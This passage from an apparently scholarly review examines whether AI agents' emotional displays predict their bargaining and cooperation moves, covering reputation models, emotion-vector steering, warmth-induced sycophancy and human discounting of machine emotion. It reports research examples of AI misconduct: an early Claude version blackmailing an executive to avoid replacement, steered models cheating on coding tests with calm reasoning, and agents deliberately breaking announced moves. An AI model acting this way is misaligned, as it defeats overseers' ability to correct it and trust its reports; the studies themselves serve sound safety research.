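Reputation has the advantage that an honest sender doesn't have to give anything up in advance. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* models a community in which people consider displays when they judge one another's reputations. Fifty simulated players meet at random, each with a good or bad reputation. Some always defect, and others cooperate only with players who have a good reputation. Each player also shows either the cooperative or the competitive pattern of joy and regret that de Melo and Terada gave their computer player.

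The model starts from image scoring, a rule under which cooperating earns a good name and defecting earns a bad one. It adds one exception, letting a player with a good name keep it after defecting if the player's expressions are cooperative. The idea came from experiments in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021), which found that people use expressions to forgive some defectors and punish some cooperators.

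Image scoring unfairly gives a bad reputation to cooperators who defect by accident or refuse to help a known cheat. The new rule can protect both. In the main simulations, players sometimes acted against their intentions, misread a partner's reputation or recorded the wrong reputation, each about once in 500 interactions. Cooperation rose as observers considered expressions more often, peaking when they did so about 95% of the time. It then collapsed as they came to rely on expressions every time.

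The new rule's advantage over image scoring was greatest when an error occurred about once in 50 interactions. At one error in five, the advantage almost disappeared for mistakes in acting or in recording reputations, though the rule performed better when players misread a partner's reputation.

The rule limits false displays without detecting them. Suppose observers consider expressions 90% of the time and judge by conduct alone otherwise. A player who always defects while showing a cooperative expression has a 10% chance of losing its good reputation each time, and on average loses it after ten defections. From then on the expression doesn't help, because under the rule, observers forgive only players who still have a good reputation. A cooperator who loses its good reputation by accident regains it the next time it cooperates.

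Gratch (2025), a co-author of the model, writes in *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?* that defectors who feigned cooperative emotions were "identified and punished over time". This overstates what the model's observers can do. They cannot identify a false expression, and they punish defectors only because they sometimes ignore expressions.

Displays may add little when observers have better information. Another rule, called stern judging, also considers the recipient's reputation. In preliminary tests, it was so robust to errors that considering expressions brought no improvement. So an agent's expressions of regret are most useful when its record is hard to interpret.

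The model assumes that everyone learns about reputations immediately and perfectly, but a cheat may be able to hide what it did. Sadedin, Duéñez-Guzmán and Leibo (2023), in *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*, studied this danger with 500 simulated agents that formed pairs and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some agents kept a feeling towards their partner, which they updated after each interaction and which guided their next choice. Others responded only to the latest interaction. The partner could not see the feeling, so it was not a display.

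When partners sometimes misread each other's moves, running feelings made cooperation more resilient. The researchers then let agents pay to defect while appearing to cooperate. When this deceit was free or cheap, cooperation collapsed under most conditions, and running feelings often made the collapse worse. One likely reason is that many agents with warm feelings would cooperate after almost anything except obvious exploitation, so partners who hid their defection could keep exploiting them.

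Sadedin and colleagues found that cooperation recovered when the fee for deceit was very high and agents could also test each other in low-stakes interactions before committing themselves. The highest fee they tried was 1.6 points, less than the 2 extra points an agent earned by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating. For an AI agent, the fee may be close to zero. If a seller's agent describes parts as slightly better than they are and buyers never notice, it will keep its good reputation, and its friendly messages will seem to match its conduct.

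A cheat whose conduct becomes known can change its name. In the ten-round example, a cheat that takes a new name and a new partner every round could earn 7 points a round, or 70 in total, compared with 50 for a cooperator who stays with one partner. Requiring a payment at the start of each relationship would help. At 3 points per partner, the serial cheat earns 40 and the cooperator 47. Above 4 points, the serial cheat would do better without anyone's trust. But honest newcomers would have to pay too. A market could avoid this by attaching reputations to the companies behind agents instead of to the agents' names, as long as companies cannot easily hide behind new subsidiaries.

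### Checking a display against the agent

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* notes that an apology can also work if nobody can fake it, or if it is partly costly and partly hard to fake. People cannot inspect one another's minds to check an apology, but an AI agent is software, so in principle someone could inspect what produces its displays. To be useful to the other side, the inspection would have to show that a rule connects the display to a fact about the agent, and that this rule governs the agent during the actual deal. In a price negotiation, it would also have to avoid revealing more than the display is meant to reveal.

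Suppose an online marketplace hosts the forklift sale. The buying company enters its price limit, which the dealer cannot see, and the marketplace marks a complaint as verified only if the quote exceeds that limit. The dealer can cut the price to €10,000 for buyers with a verified complaint and hold it at €11,500 for the rest. It then earns an extra €1,000 from half the buyers and €2,500 from the other half, an average of €1,750. Without verification, its best policy is to hold the price for everyone, which earns an average of €1,250. Buyers with the lower limit, who would have gone without a forklift, can now buy one.

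But a company could enter €10,000 and raise the limit if the dealer refuses to lower the price, so the marketplace would have to stop it from paying more than the entered amount in that sale. That rule would let a company willing to pay €12,000 deliberately bind its agent to €10,000. The agent's complaint would then be true, and the dealer would have to cut the price or lose the sale. If every company did this, the dealer would earn €1,000 each time, less than it earned without verification. An accurate display can therefore leave the receiver worse off when the sender can choose the fact it reports.

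Verification is more promising in a social dilemma, where both sides can gain from the truth. If an auditor confirmed that an agent chooses both its moves and its expressions to maximize the players' combined payoff, its partner could rely on its display of joy after mutual cooperation. An agent that intended to cheat could pass the audit only by adopting the same objective, which would mean giving up cheating.

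If a language model has no explicit objective to inspect, an auditor could instead run it through many trial negotiations with different price limits and count its complaints. If it complained about 120 of 200 quotes with a low limit and 40 of 200 with a high one, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 3, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 4. The dealer could use this estimate without seeing the agent's instructions. The estimate would hold only for the version and instructions tested, and only if the real negotiations resembled the trials.

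An auditor could also look inside the model for an emotion vector, a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. The auditor might confirm that activity related to disappointment was high when the agent wrote "really disappointed", so the words would match an internal state. But a deployer could tell every agent that it had been hoping to pay €8,000. Each quote might then produce both the internal activity and the complaint, whatever the agent's limit.

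The deployer may also control the check. It could submit one version of its agent for testing and use another, change the instructions after the test, or choose an auditor who depends on its business. The partner needs evidence about the agent it is negotiating with, from an auditor who would be worse off for certifying it falsely.

Such a check does not have to be perfect. Suppose the marketplace verifies every complaint from buyers with the lower limit but also verifies some false complaints from buyers with the higher limit, and companies cannot choose their limits strategically. The dealer should still cut the price after a verified complaint unless more than two-thirds of the higher-limit buyers can get a false complaint verified.

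## Do an AI agent's displays match what it does next?

How a language model's words and choices are connected determines whether its angry messages tend to come before walkouts and its friendly ones before concessions. Game theory alone isn't enough to predict this.

There is good reason to expect some connection between an agent's displays and its next move. A language model writes in small pieces, computing each one from all the text before it. When a purchasing agent complains about a quote and then rejects it, the same quote, instructions and internal activity can influence both the complaint and the rejection, because the model writes both in this way. If the agent writes that it is furious, that sentence also becomes part of the text from which it computes its next move. In the human writing that models learn from, furious people presumably walk out more often than cheerful people do,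 so the sentence may make the agent more likely to walk out.

An angry message could therefore be a sign of a coming walkout without anyone intending it, because the same mechanism produces both, as in Frank's theory of human emotion. But a deployer can rewrite a model's instructions, which may break this link. Even a display that predicts a walkout may not reveal the highest price the agent could pay.

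### Buyers with an assigned emotion

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) tested how an assigned emotion changes what a bargaining agent does. A buyer and a seller, both run by the same language model, haggled over one of 350 real products, from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. Each round, the seller named a price, and the buyer accepted it, rejected it or kept bargaining. The researchers gave each side one of five emotions or a neutral prompt, which made 36 pairings. They ran each pairing three times per product at each of two budgets and with each of five models, for a total of about 378,000 negotiations.

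| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | Still bargaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% |
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% |

A seller could have predicted a lot from the buyer's tone, which human readers matched to the assigned emotion in 72% to 86% of cases. But the tone revealed nothing about the buyer's budget, because the researchers assigned emotions and budgets independently.

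Predicting a walkout did not give the seller a reason to cut the price either. In the earlier forklift example, a price cut would have kept the angry buyer from leaving. Here, sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, and the angry buyers still left. (That comparison uses average concessions in dollars, so it mostly reflects the most expensive products.)

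These results weaken the argument that displays can be ignored because a deployer can make an agent sound furious without changing what it will pay. Almost none of the angry buyers bought anything, even though in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price.

Besides naming an emotion, the full prompt told angry agents to "respond firmly" and happy ones to keep a cooperative tone, and this advice alone could have produced the gap. Luca and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that named the emotion but left out the advice. The deal rates hardly changed, averaging 0.4% for angry buyers and 28.9% for happy ones.

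Even so, the researchers had chosen the emotion that the agents acted out. A model that has learned how angry buyers behave may imitate all of that behavior, including walking out. If an agent complains without such an instruction, a dealer can't assume that it will also walk out.

In the other half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was 20% below what the product had cost the seller, so no deal could satisfy both sides' instructions. The researchers did this to test whether the agents would respect their limits, and the agents mostly did. Counting only the negotiations in which a deal was possible would roughly double the deal rates, but happy buyers would still do far better than angry ones.

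The scoring may have exaggerated the gap. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the messages and judged whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or kept bargaining, and it may have mistaken some furious counteroffers for rejections.

The negotiating models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were also old by late 2026. Angry buyers almost never closed a deal with any of the five, so the pattern is not limited to one model, but newer models may be better at sounding angry while bargaining sensibly.

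Anger predicted different behavior in sellers. Angry sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast as neutral ones, although people usually take anger as a sign that a bargainer has a tough limit. But in the deals angry sellers closed, buyers got only 7.8% off the retail price, compared with 16% from neutral sellers. A dealer who had learned what anger means from purchasing agents could easily misread a selling agent.

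### Emotion vectors inside Claude

An assigned emotion is part of the prompt, so it could affect an agent's tone and its decisions separately. Researchers can test the connection between the two more directly by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

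Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers at each point in the text. To calculate each emotion's vector, they averaged the activity over about 1,200 stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

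To check that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken a painkiller. As the dose rose towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

They then tested the vectors' effects by steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an option raised that option's rating by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, that is enough to raise an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, enough to reduce that chance from 50% to about 15%. So the vectors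 that respond to emotional text also influence choices, which would have to be true for displays to indicate what an agent will do.

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials, though the released model rarely does this. Steering the early version towards desperation raised the rate, and steering it towards calm lowered it. Moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model tell the whole company about the affair instead, which destroyed its leverage.

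In another experiment, the model had to write code under requirements it could not meet honestly, though it could pass the tests by cheating. Adding the "calm" vector reduced cheating. When the researchers subtracted it, the model cheated more and its text contained outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the written reasoning was composed and methodical.

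A calm display can therefore accompany an internal state that drives misconduct, so calm is much weaker evidence about that state than an outburst is. Suppose an agent is in a desperate state in 20% of negotiations and has an outburst in half of those but in no others. An outburst then makes desperation certain, but its absence lowers the probability only from 20% to 11%. Anthropic suggests that training models to suppress emotional expression could teach them to hide such states.

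Steering may push a model further than any real negotiation would. But the "desperate" vector also changed without steering. In one coding task, it became more active each time the model failed, spiked as the model considered cheating and subsided once the cheating solution passed the tests.

The vectors track the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, not a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, for example, they temporarily follow the character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors' activity just before a reply closely predicted their activity during the reply's first 20 tokens, or pieces of text (r = 0.87). Their activity at the end of the user's message predicted it less well (r = 0.59).

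An angry sentence is therefore more likely to predict a decision in the same message than a move five rounds later. An outburst in round two could still influence round seven, but that would be because the model can refer back to the transcript, not because it had stayed angry.

The same finding may explain why the angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* walked out. Playing an angry buyer may activate the same "angry" vector in a model as responding to an insult does, and the vector could then affect the model's decision as well as its tone. This is only a guess, because Luca and colleagues did not examine their models' internal activity.

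The lack of a lasting mood matters for Frank's theory because a threat is credible only if the anger lasts until it is time to carry out the threat. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion vectors influence a model's behavior but argues that this does not amount to a stable character. Zare says a character needs a history in which emotional episodes accumulate and a sense of self that connects them to lasting values. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that Claude's vectors change its output without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. A dealer can therefore infer less about what an agent will do next from one outburst than they could with a person, whose anger tends to last and to affect everything they do for a while.

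### When words and choices separate

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also found emotion vectors in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the emotions again differed mainly in how pleasant they are. But emotion steering affects small models' choices much less consistently.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from descriptions of real events and used them to steer more than 20 models, most with four billion parameters or fewer. They had the models make decisions based on seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. For each decision, they measured how far steering moved the choice, as a share of the possible range. They also measured how much of this movement was in the direction expected from studies of people, counting movement the other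 way as negative.

| Model and type of steering | Average movement | Net movement in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, emotion | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, random | 38.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, emotion | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, random | 25.2% | 0.1% |

Steering models with random vectors changed their choices about as much as steering with emotion vectors did, so only the direction of the change is evidence of an effect specific to emotion. Emotion steering shifted Qwen's choices slightly in the direction that emotions shift people's choices overall, and considerably more (32%) when it had to accept or reject an offer in the ultimatum game. Gemma's choices shifted in no consistent direction. In an escalation game, where players can keep bidding to avoid taking a loss, several models' choices shifted slightly in the opposite direction from people's.

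The steering itself may be part of the problem. In a separate check, the researchers steered one layer of a Qwen model at a time and asked the model which emotion it felt. At a strength typical of the main experiments, the intended emotion ranked first in 20 of 88 layers for anger, three for happiness and none for sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. The main experiments steered many layers at once, which should have had a stronger effect, but the vectors may still not have produced all six emotions reliably. The results are therefore better evidence that emotion is hard to control in these models than of how it affects them.

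In 18 of 23 models, steering shifted choices more when the model reasoned step by step first. Among Qwen3 models, longer reasoning was associated with more emotional words and larger shifts in choice. Reasoning text may therefore contain clues to what an agent will do, but the other side in a negotiation normally cannot see it.

Models with similar representations of emotion can still behave differently. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured how close 21 emotion vectors lay to one another in each of 12 models. The arrangement was nearly the same in five model families. For example, the distances in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.81. Yet when a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in 80% of cases and Llama in 20%. Llama was also better at following format rules, such as answering in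 exactly three sentences, scoring 0.85 against Qwen's 0.61.

This is only one pair of models, and neither test involved bargaining or measured what the models did when a particular emotion was active. Two models could represent anger and fear in the same way but respond to them differently. The comparison does suggest that a dealer should not assume that lessons from one company's agent will apply to another's, even if their models represent emotions similarly.

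What a single model says can also fail to match what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B towards altruism and forgiveness. These are traits rather than emotions, but they often appear as warmth. When the model could divide $100 however it liked, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with altruism steering. But in a game where it had to compensate someone for an earlier loss, strong altruism steering tripled its rating for altruistic language while raising its payment by only half.

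The steered model sometimes wrote more forgivingly but acted less so, as in a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent only about $30, while the unsteered model tended to express sympathy for the partner and cite the benefits of investing. GPT-4.1-mini, another model, rated how forgiving the text sounded, and people might have rated it differently. Still, a partner who relied on the steered model's tone would have expected more money than it sent.

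More capable models can also say one thing and do another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then acted. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and almost none in another. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had privately planned more than 90% of the broken announcements in advance. The announcements were statements of intention, not emotional displays. But the same kind of system produced both the announcements and the moves that contradicted them, so a shared origin is not enough to make words match actions.

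### Warmth and accuracy

People tend to read warmth as a sign of good intentions, and may expect a warm agent to be more honest with them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warm changes more than its tone. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

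The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors.

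A deployer is more likely to set an agent's tone with a prompt than by retraining the model. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested such prompts on two models. Prompts asking for warmth also increased errors, though less consistently. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

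Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, or more. A Llama model's score on maths problems fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the original replies but rose to 0.41 after training on the warm ones. The researchers think the damage came mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

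The two sets of results may be compatible. The second study trained smaller models on nearly ten times as many conversations, so the training itself may have done more harm. The cold replies in the first study were also more direct and concise than ordinary ones, which may have helped on factual questions.

The second study also found some evidence against uniform warmth. When the training data matched the tests more closely, training a Llama model to be warm everywhere lowered its score on an honesty test from 0.50 to 0.27, while training it to be warm only when giving emotional support lowered it to 0.42. The other two models also scored lower with uniform warmth than with limited warmth. However, this part of the study had no neutral-tone version, and the training that limited warmth also taught the models to be firm in some cases and professional in others.

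The effect of a friendly persona also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 open models and found that an agreeable persona made some, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, much more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. In others it made little difference or had the opposite effect.

None of these tests involved bargaining. A warm selling agent might help the buyer by agreeing too readily that its price is too high, but it could also mislead the buyer by agreeing too readily that its product will do whatever the buyer hopes. Still, the results suggest that warmth is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a buyer should check a friendly agent's claims as carefully as anyone else's.

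### The missing experiment

The most direct test would record the emotions that agents show without instruction while they bargain, then compare them with the agents' later moves. Some studies come close, such as *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), which measured the emotional tone of agents negotiating a refund and how far they moved from their first offer. But it also assigned the agents personalities, which could have affected both their tone and their concessions.

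*From Apology to Action* (2026) compares what agents write in a social dilemma with what they do next. In one exchange, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both sides then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), two researchers read each conversation between a person and an AI agent without seeing the person's decision, and recorded whether the person had promised to cooperate. People defected after 27.6% of these promises. Researchers could label an agent's displays of anger or disappointment in the same way, without knowing its price limit or next move.

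For the forklift sale, they could count a purchasing agent's complaints under different price limits, as an auditor would, without changing its tone. If the agent complained in 60% of negotiations with the low limit and 20% with the high one, as in the earlier example, about 20 negotiations with each limit would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 30% and 25%, they would need about 1,250 with each limit, which is still practical when both sides are software.

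The researchers would also have to check whether bids and emotion together predict an agent's next move better than bids alone, because a buyer that has raised its bid by only €50 in three rounds may be about to leave whatever its tone. The results would not apply to agents whose tone has been tuned for profit, as it is in EvoEmo.

They could then repeat the experiment with one added instruction, telling the agent to sound angry but accept any price within its limit. If its anger no longer predicted walkouts, the connection would be a habit that any deployer could remove with a one-sentence instruction. If the agent still walked out of deals within its limit, its anger would be much closer to an index.

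## Do people discount emotion shown by a machine?

A dealer who knows that a complaint comes from software can give it less weight than the same complaint from a person. If people give such displays little or no weight, the empty-talk view is right and false displays do little harm. But if people discount them only slightly or not at all, deployers can profit from displays that carry no information.

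Discounting an AI agent's emotion protects the other party only if the discount is large. In the forklift sale, a human buyer's complaint tripled the odds that the buyer had the low price limit, which raised the dealer's estimate of that probability from 50% to 75%. Suppose the dealer gives an AI agent's complaint half as much weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of 3, or about 1.7. The estimate then rises to 63%, still above the 60% at which the dealer should cut the price. If AI agents complain whatever their limit, this dealer loses the same €250 a sale as one who applies no discount. To hold the price, the dealer would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the complaint's weight.

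Discounting a machine's emotions is also different from treating machines worse in general. Someone may cooperate less with machines than with people and still respond as strongly to a machine's smile as to a person's. To detect a discount, researchers have to vary both the emotion and the supposed sender, and check whether the emotion has a smaller effect when people think the sender is a machine.

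### Changing only who controls the face

Two theories make opposite predictions. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people automatically treat computers that show social cues as they treat other people. Jim Blascovich and colleagues argued that a virtual character influences people more when they believe a person controls it.

De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), tested this with two games. They told some participants that the on-screen character was a computer program "designed to make decisions just like other people", and told others that another participant controlled it. A program controlled it in both cases. In a 20-round dilemma, the program defected first, then played tit-for-tat, and showed either the cooperative or the competitive pattern of joy and regret. In a six-round sale of mobile phones, modelled on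 van Kleef's, it made everyone the same offers and looked either angry or neutral.

| | Participants thought it was a program | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperation with cooperative faces | 64% | 73% |
| Dilemma: cooperation with competitive faces | 54% | 55% |
| Sale: points conceded to an angry face | 167 | 287 |
| Sale: points conceded to a neutral face | 157 | 102 |

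In both games, the effect of emotion was statistically significant only when people thought a person was in control. In the dilemma, the effect size r was 0.33 for a supposed person and 0.18 for a program. In the sale, the figures were 0.50 and 0.03. By convention, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

But two effects may not reliably differ even if only one is significant. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch compare the effects directly in the same dilemma data and find no clear difference (p = 0.49). Cooperative faces raised cooperation by 18 percentage points for supposed people and 10 for programs. The analysis included only 84 participants, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 30 points larger for people to about 15 points larger for programs. Across both groups together, the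 faces clearly affected cooperation.

The sale provides better evidence of a discount. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the effect of anger differed between the two groups (p of about 0.02), but also that only 12 people faced an angry character they took for a person. Part of the difference arose because, when the face was neutral, people conceded more to a program than to a person.

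If people did discount the program's anger, it may have been because they make less effort to work out what a machine is thinking, as De Melo and colleagues suggest. They cite brain-imaging studies in which regions associated with such inferences were more active when people played against a human than against a computer. It was probably not because a program can fake anger more easily. The experimenters had told participants that players could control some of their character's behaviour, so an opponent they believed was human could also have chosen to look angry.

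In some of the group's earlier experiments, the characters had names such as "Ethan", and nobody explicitly told participants that they were playing a program. Some of the apparent responses to a machine's emotions may therefore have been responses to what participants assumed was a person.

*Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018) used a larger sample of 281 people. Each participant played three rounds with each of 18 partners, half presented as people and half as programs, whose facial expressions were cooperative, neutral or competitive. The software made the participant's first two choices so that they would see the relevant expressions, and the participant made the third.

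The faces accounted for 5.8% of the variation in cooperation that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared), and whether the partner was supposedly a person accounted for 5.2%. This time the two factors interacted, and the interaction accounted for 2.2%. People cooperated more with a supposed person than with a program when the face was cooperative or neutral, but equally little with both when it was competitive. The faces therefore made more difference when people thought they were playing a person, which is consistent with people partly discounting emotion shown by a machine.

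The experimenters also varied how they presented the same payoffs. People cooperated more when the presentation emphasised cooperation and less when it emphasised exploitation (2.7%), but the presentation did not change the effect of the faces.

*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) found nearly the opposite pattern. De Melo and Terada had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds with one partner, supposedly either a person or a machine. The partner's virtual face looked typical of one of the two countries. When the face looked foreign, participants cooperated with people in 41% of rounds and with machines in 34%. The gap appeared with competitive and neutral expressions, but not clearly with cooperative ones. A friendly display thus seemed to help machines at least as much as people.

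When the face looked local, participants cooperated equally with people and machines, and emotion had the same effect whether the partner was labelled a person or a machine. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with cooperative faces and 29% with competitive ones. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore a machine's emotions.

The two larger studies may have reached different results because of their designs. In the 2018 study, each participant kept switching between partners labelled as people and partners labelled as programs, which may have drawn attention to the label. In the 2019 study, each participant had only one partner and could concentrate on how it behaved. A dealer who handles human and AI buyers side by side is closer to the 2018 participants. But neither study tested this explanation, and together they do not show that people generally discount a machine's emotion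 enough to protect them.

### When the partner's moves are better evidence

People may also stop attending to a face because they have better evidence, such as how the agent plays. In their 2020 experiment, de Melo and Terada crossed cooperative and competitive faces with generous and extortionate strategies. Generous play raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points (partial eta squared = 0.225), and cooperative faces raised it by about 10 (partial eta squared = 0.024).

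The faces changed behaviour when the partner was generous (r = 0.23) but had no clear effect when the partner was extortionate (p = 0.45). Participants also rated the extortionate partner's emotions as less genuine than the generous partner's (3.98 against 4.94 on a scale from 1 to 7). The difference came from the cooperative faces. Participants found the competitive faces equally genuine from both partners, presumably because joy at exploiting someone is believable from either.

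Bayes' rule may explain why the same smile would matter less from an extortionist. In the earlier example, a smile after mutual cooperation raised the estimate that a partner was a cooperator from 50% to 80%. If the partner's moves had already lowered the estimate to 5%, the same smile would raise it only to 17%, which may be too little to change anyone's choice.

Another, less interesting explanation is that people playing against the extortionist saw fewer of the expressions that could have influenced them. The two patterns of expression differed only after rounds in which the participant had cooperated, and people cooperated less with the extortionist.

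It is also uncertain whether the effect of the faces depended on strategy. The ordinary test of the interaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.068). De Melo and Terada report a much stronger result from a second test, of whether cooperation was highest when a generous partner showed cooperative faces. But generous play had such a large effect by itself that this test could give a strong result even if the faces mattered equally with both strategies.

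In 2021, de Melo and colleagues added a third source of information, the partner's reputation. Before play began, they told 711 participants that their partner's reputation was good, bad or unknown, supposedly based on earlier questionnaires. The participants then played 20 rounds and rated the partner's reputation again.

| Partial eta squared | Cooperation over 20 rounds | Partner's reputation at the end |
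|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Initial reputation | 0.016 | 0.067 |
| Faces | 0.015 | 0.018 |

The faces affected cooperation about as much as the initial reputation did. Extortionists who started with a good reputation could keep it if they showed cooperative emotions. Generous partners who started with a bad reputation ended with a good one only if they also showed cooperative emotions. So people do not always disregard a friendly face when a partner behaves badly, particularly if they have another reason to give the partner the benefit of the doubt.

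In the 2020 experiment, the effect of the partner's facial expressions did not clearly change over twenty rounds, even though the expressions gave no information about the partner's next move. Participants had little opportunity to discover this, because each met only one partner with one pattern of expressions and could not see that a partner with the opposite pattern would have played the same way. A dealer who meets hundreds of purchasing agents has a better chance to learn, but only if the dealer can find out what they would have paid.

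A face can also influence people's feelings when it does not influence their choices. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the 2020 data to see how people felt after each kind of outcome. People's feelings depended more on the partner's pattern of expressions than on its strategy, while their decisions depended mainly on its strategy. Even with a selfish partner, people took more pleasure in mutual cooperation if the partner showed cooperative emotions. An agent's warmth might similarly make a customer happier with a deal without getting the company a better price, which would still be useful if the company wants the customer to return.

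Participants in the 2020 experiment thought their partner was another person, and those in the 2021 experiment probably did too. These studies show how people weigh emotion against conduct and reputation, but not whether they give a machine's emotion less weight from the start.

### Sympathy with an AI label

Research on empathy tests the effect of the label more cleanly, because experimenters can attribute the same AI-written message to a human or to an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written responses to their own emotional experiences. Participants rated the responses as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when the responses were labelled as coming from a human. The difference came mainly from responses that emphasised caring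 about the person and sharing their feelings.

Participants also found a supposedly human response less empathic when they believed that an AI had helped write it, although nobody had suggested this to them. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow." If she is right, honest human senders will also become less persuasive.

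Perry's explanation is close to costly signaling theory. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that genuine empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment, and that it loses this function when it takes little effort or is automated. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort people seemed to have made, in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. On this account, people already discount emotion shown by machines to some extent, as the empty-talk view recommends.

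However, better wording can outweigh the label. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare AI responses with ones written by humans, including trained crisis responders. People rated the AI responses as more compassionate even when they knew which ones came from an AI. This does not contradict Rubin and colleagues, who changed only the label and kept the words the same. Here the words differed too, and the AI's better wording apparently more than made up for any penalty for being an AI.

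People still tend to choose empathy from a human when they can. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference in its title, and *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the field, notes that it persists even when people have to wait for a human. Individual reactions also vary. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one person called the chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found its message kind despite knowing it was automated.

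These studies measure ratings, feelings and preferences, and none of them put participants' money at stake in a bargain. Someone who finds an agent's disappointment hollow might still lower the price to keep the sale. Feelings and behavior diverged in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. People knew they were talking to an AI companion, and many resented its replies to their goodbyes, but those replies still kept them talking.

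### Talking with an AI partner

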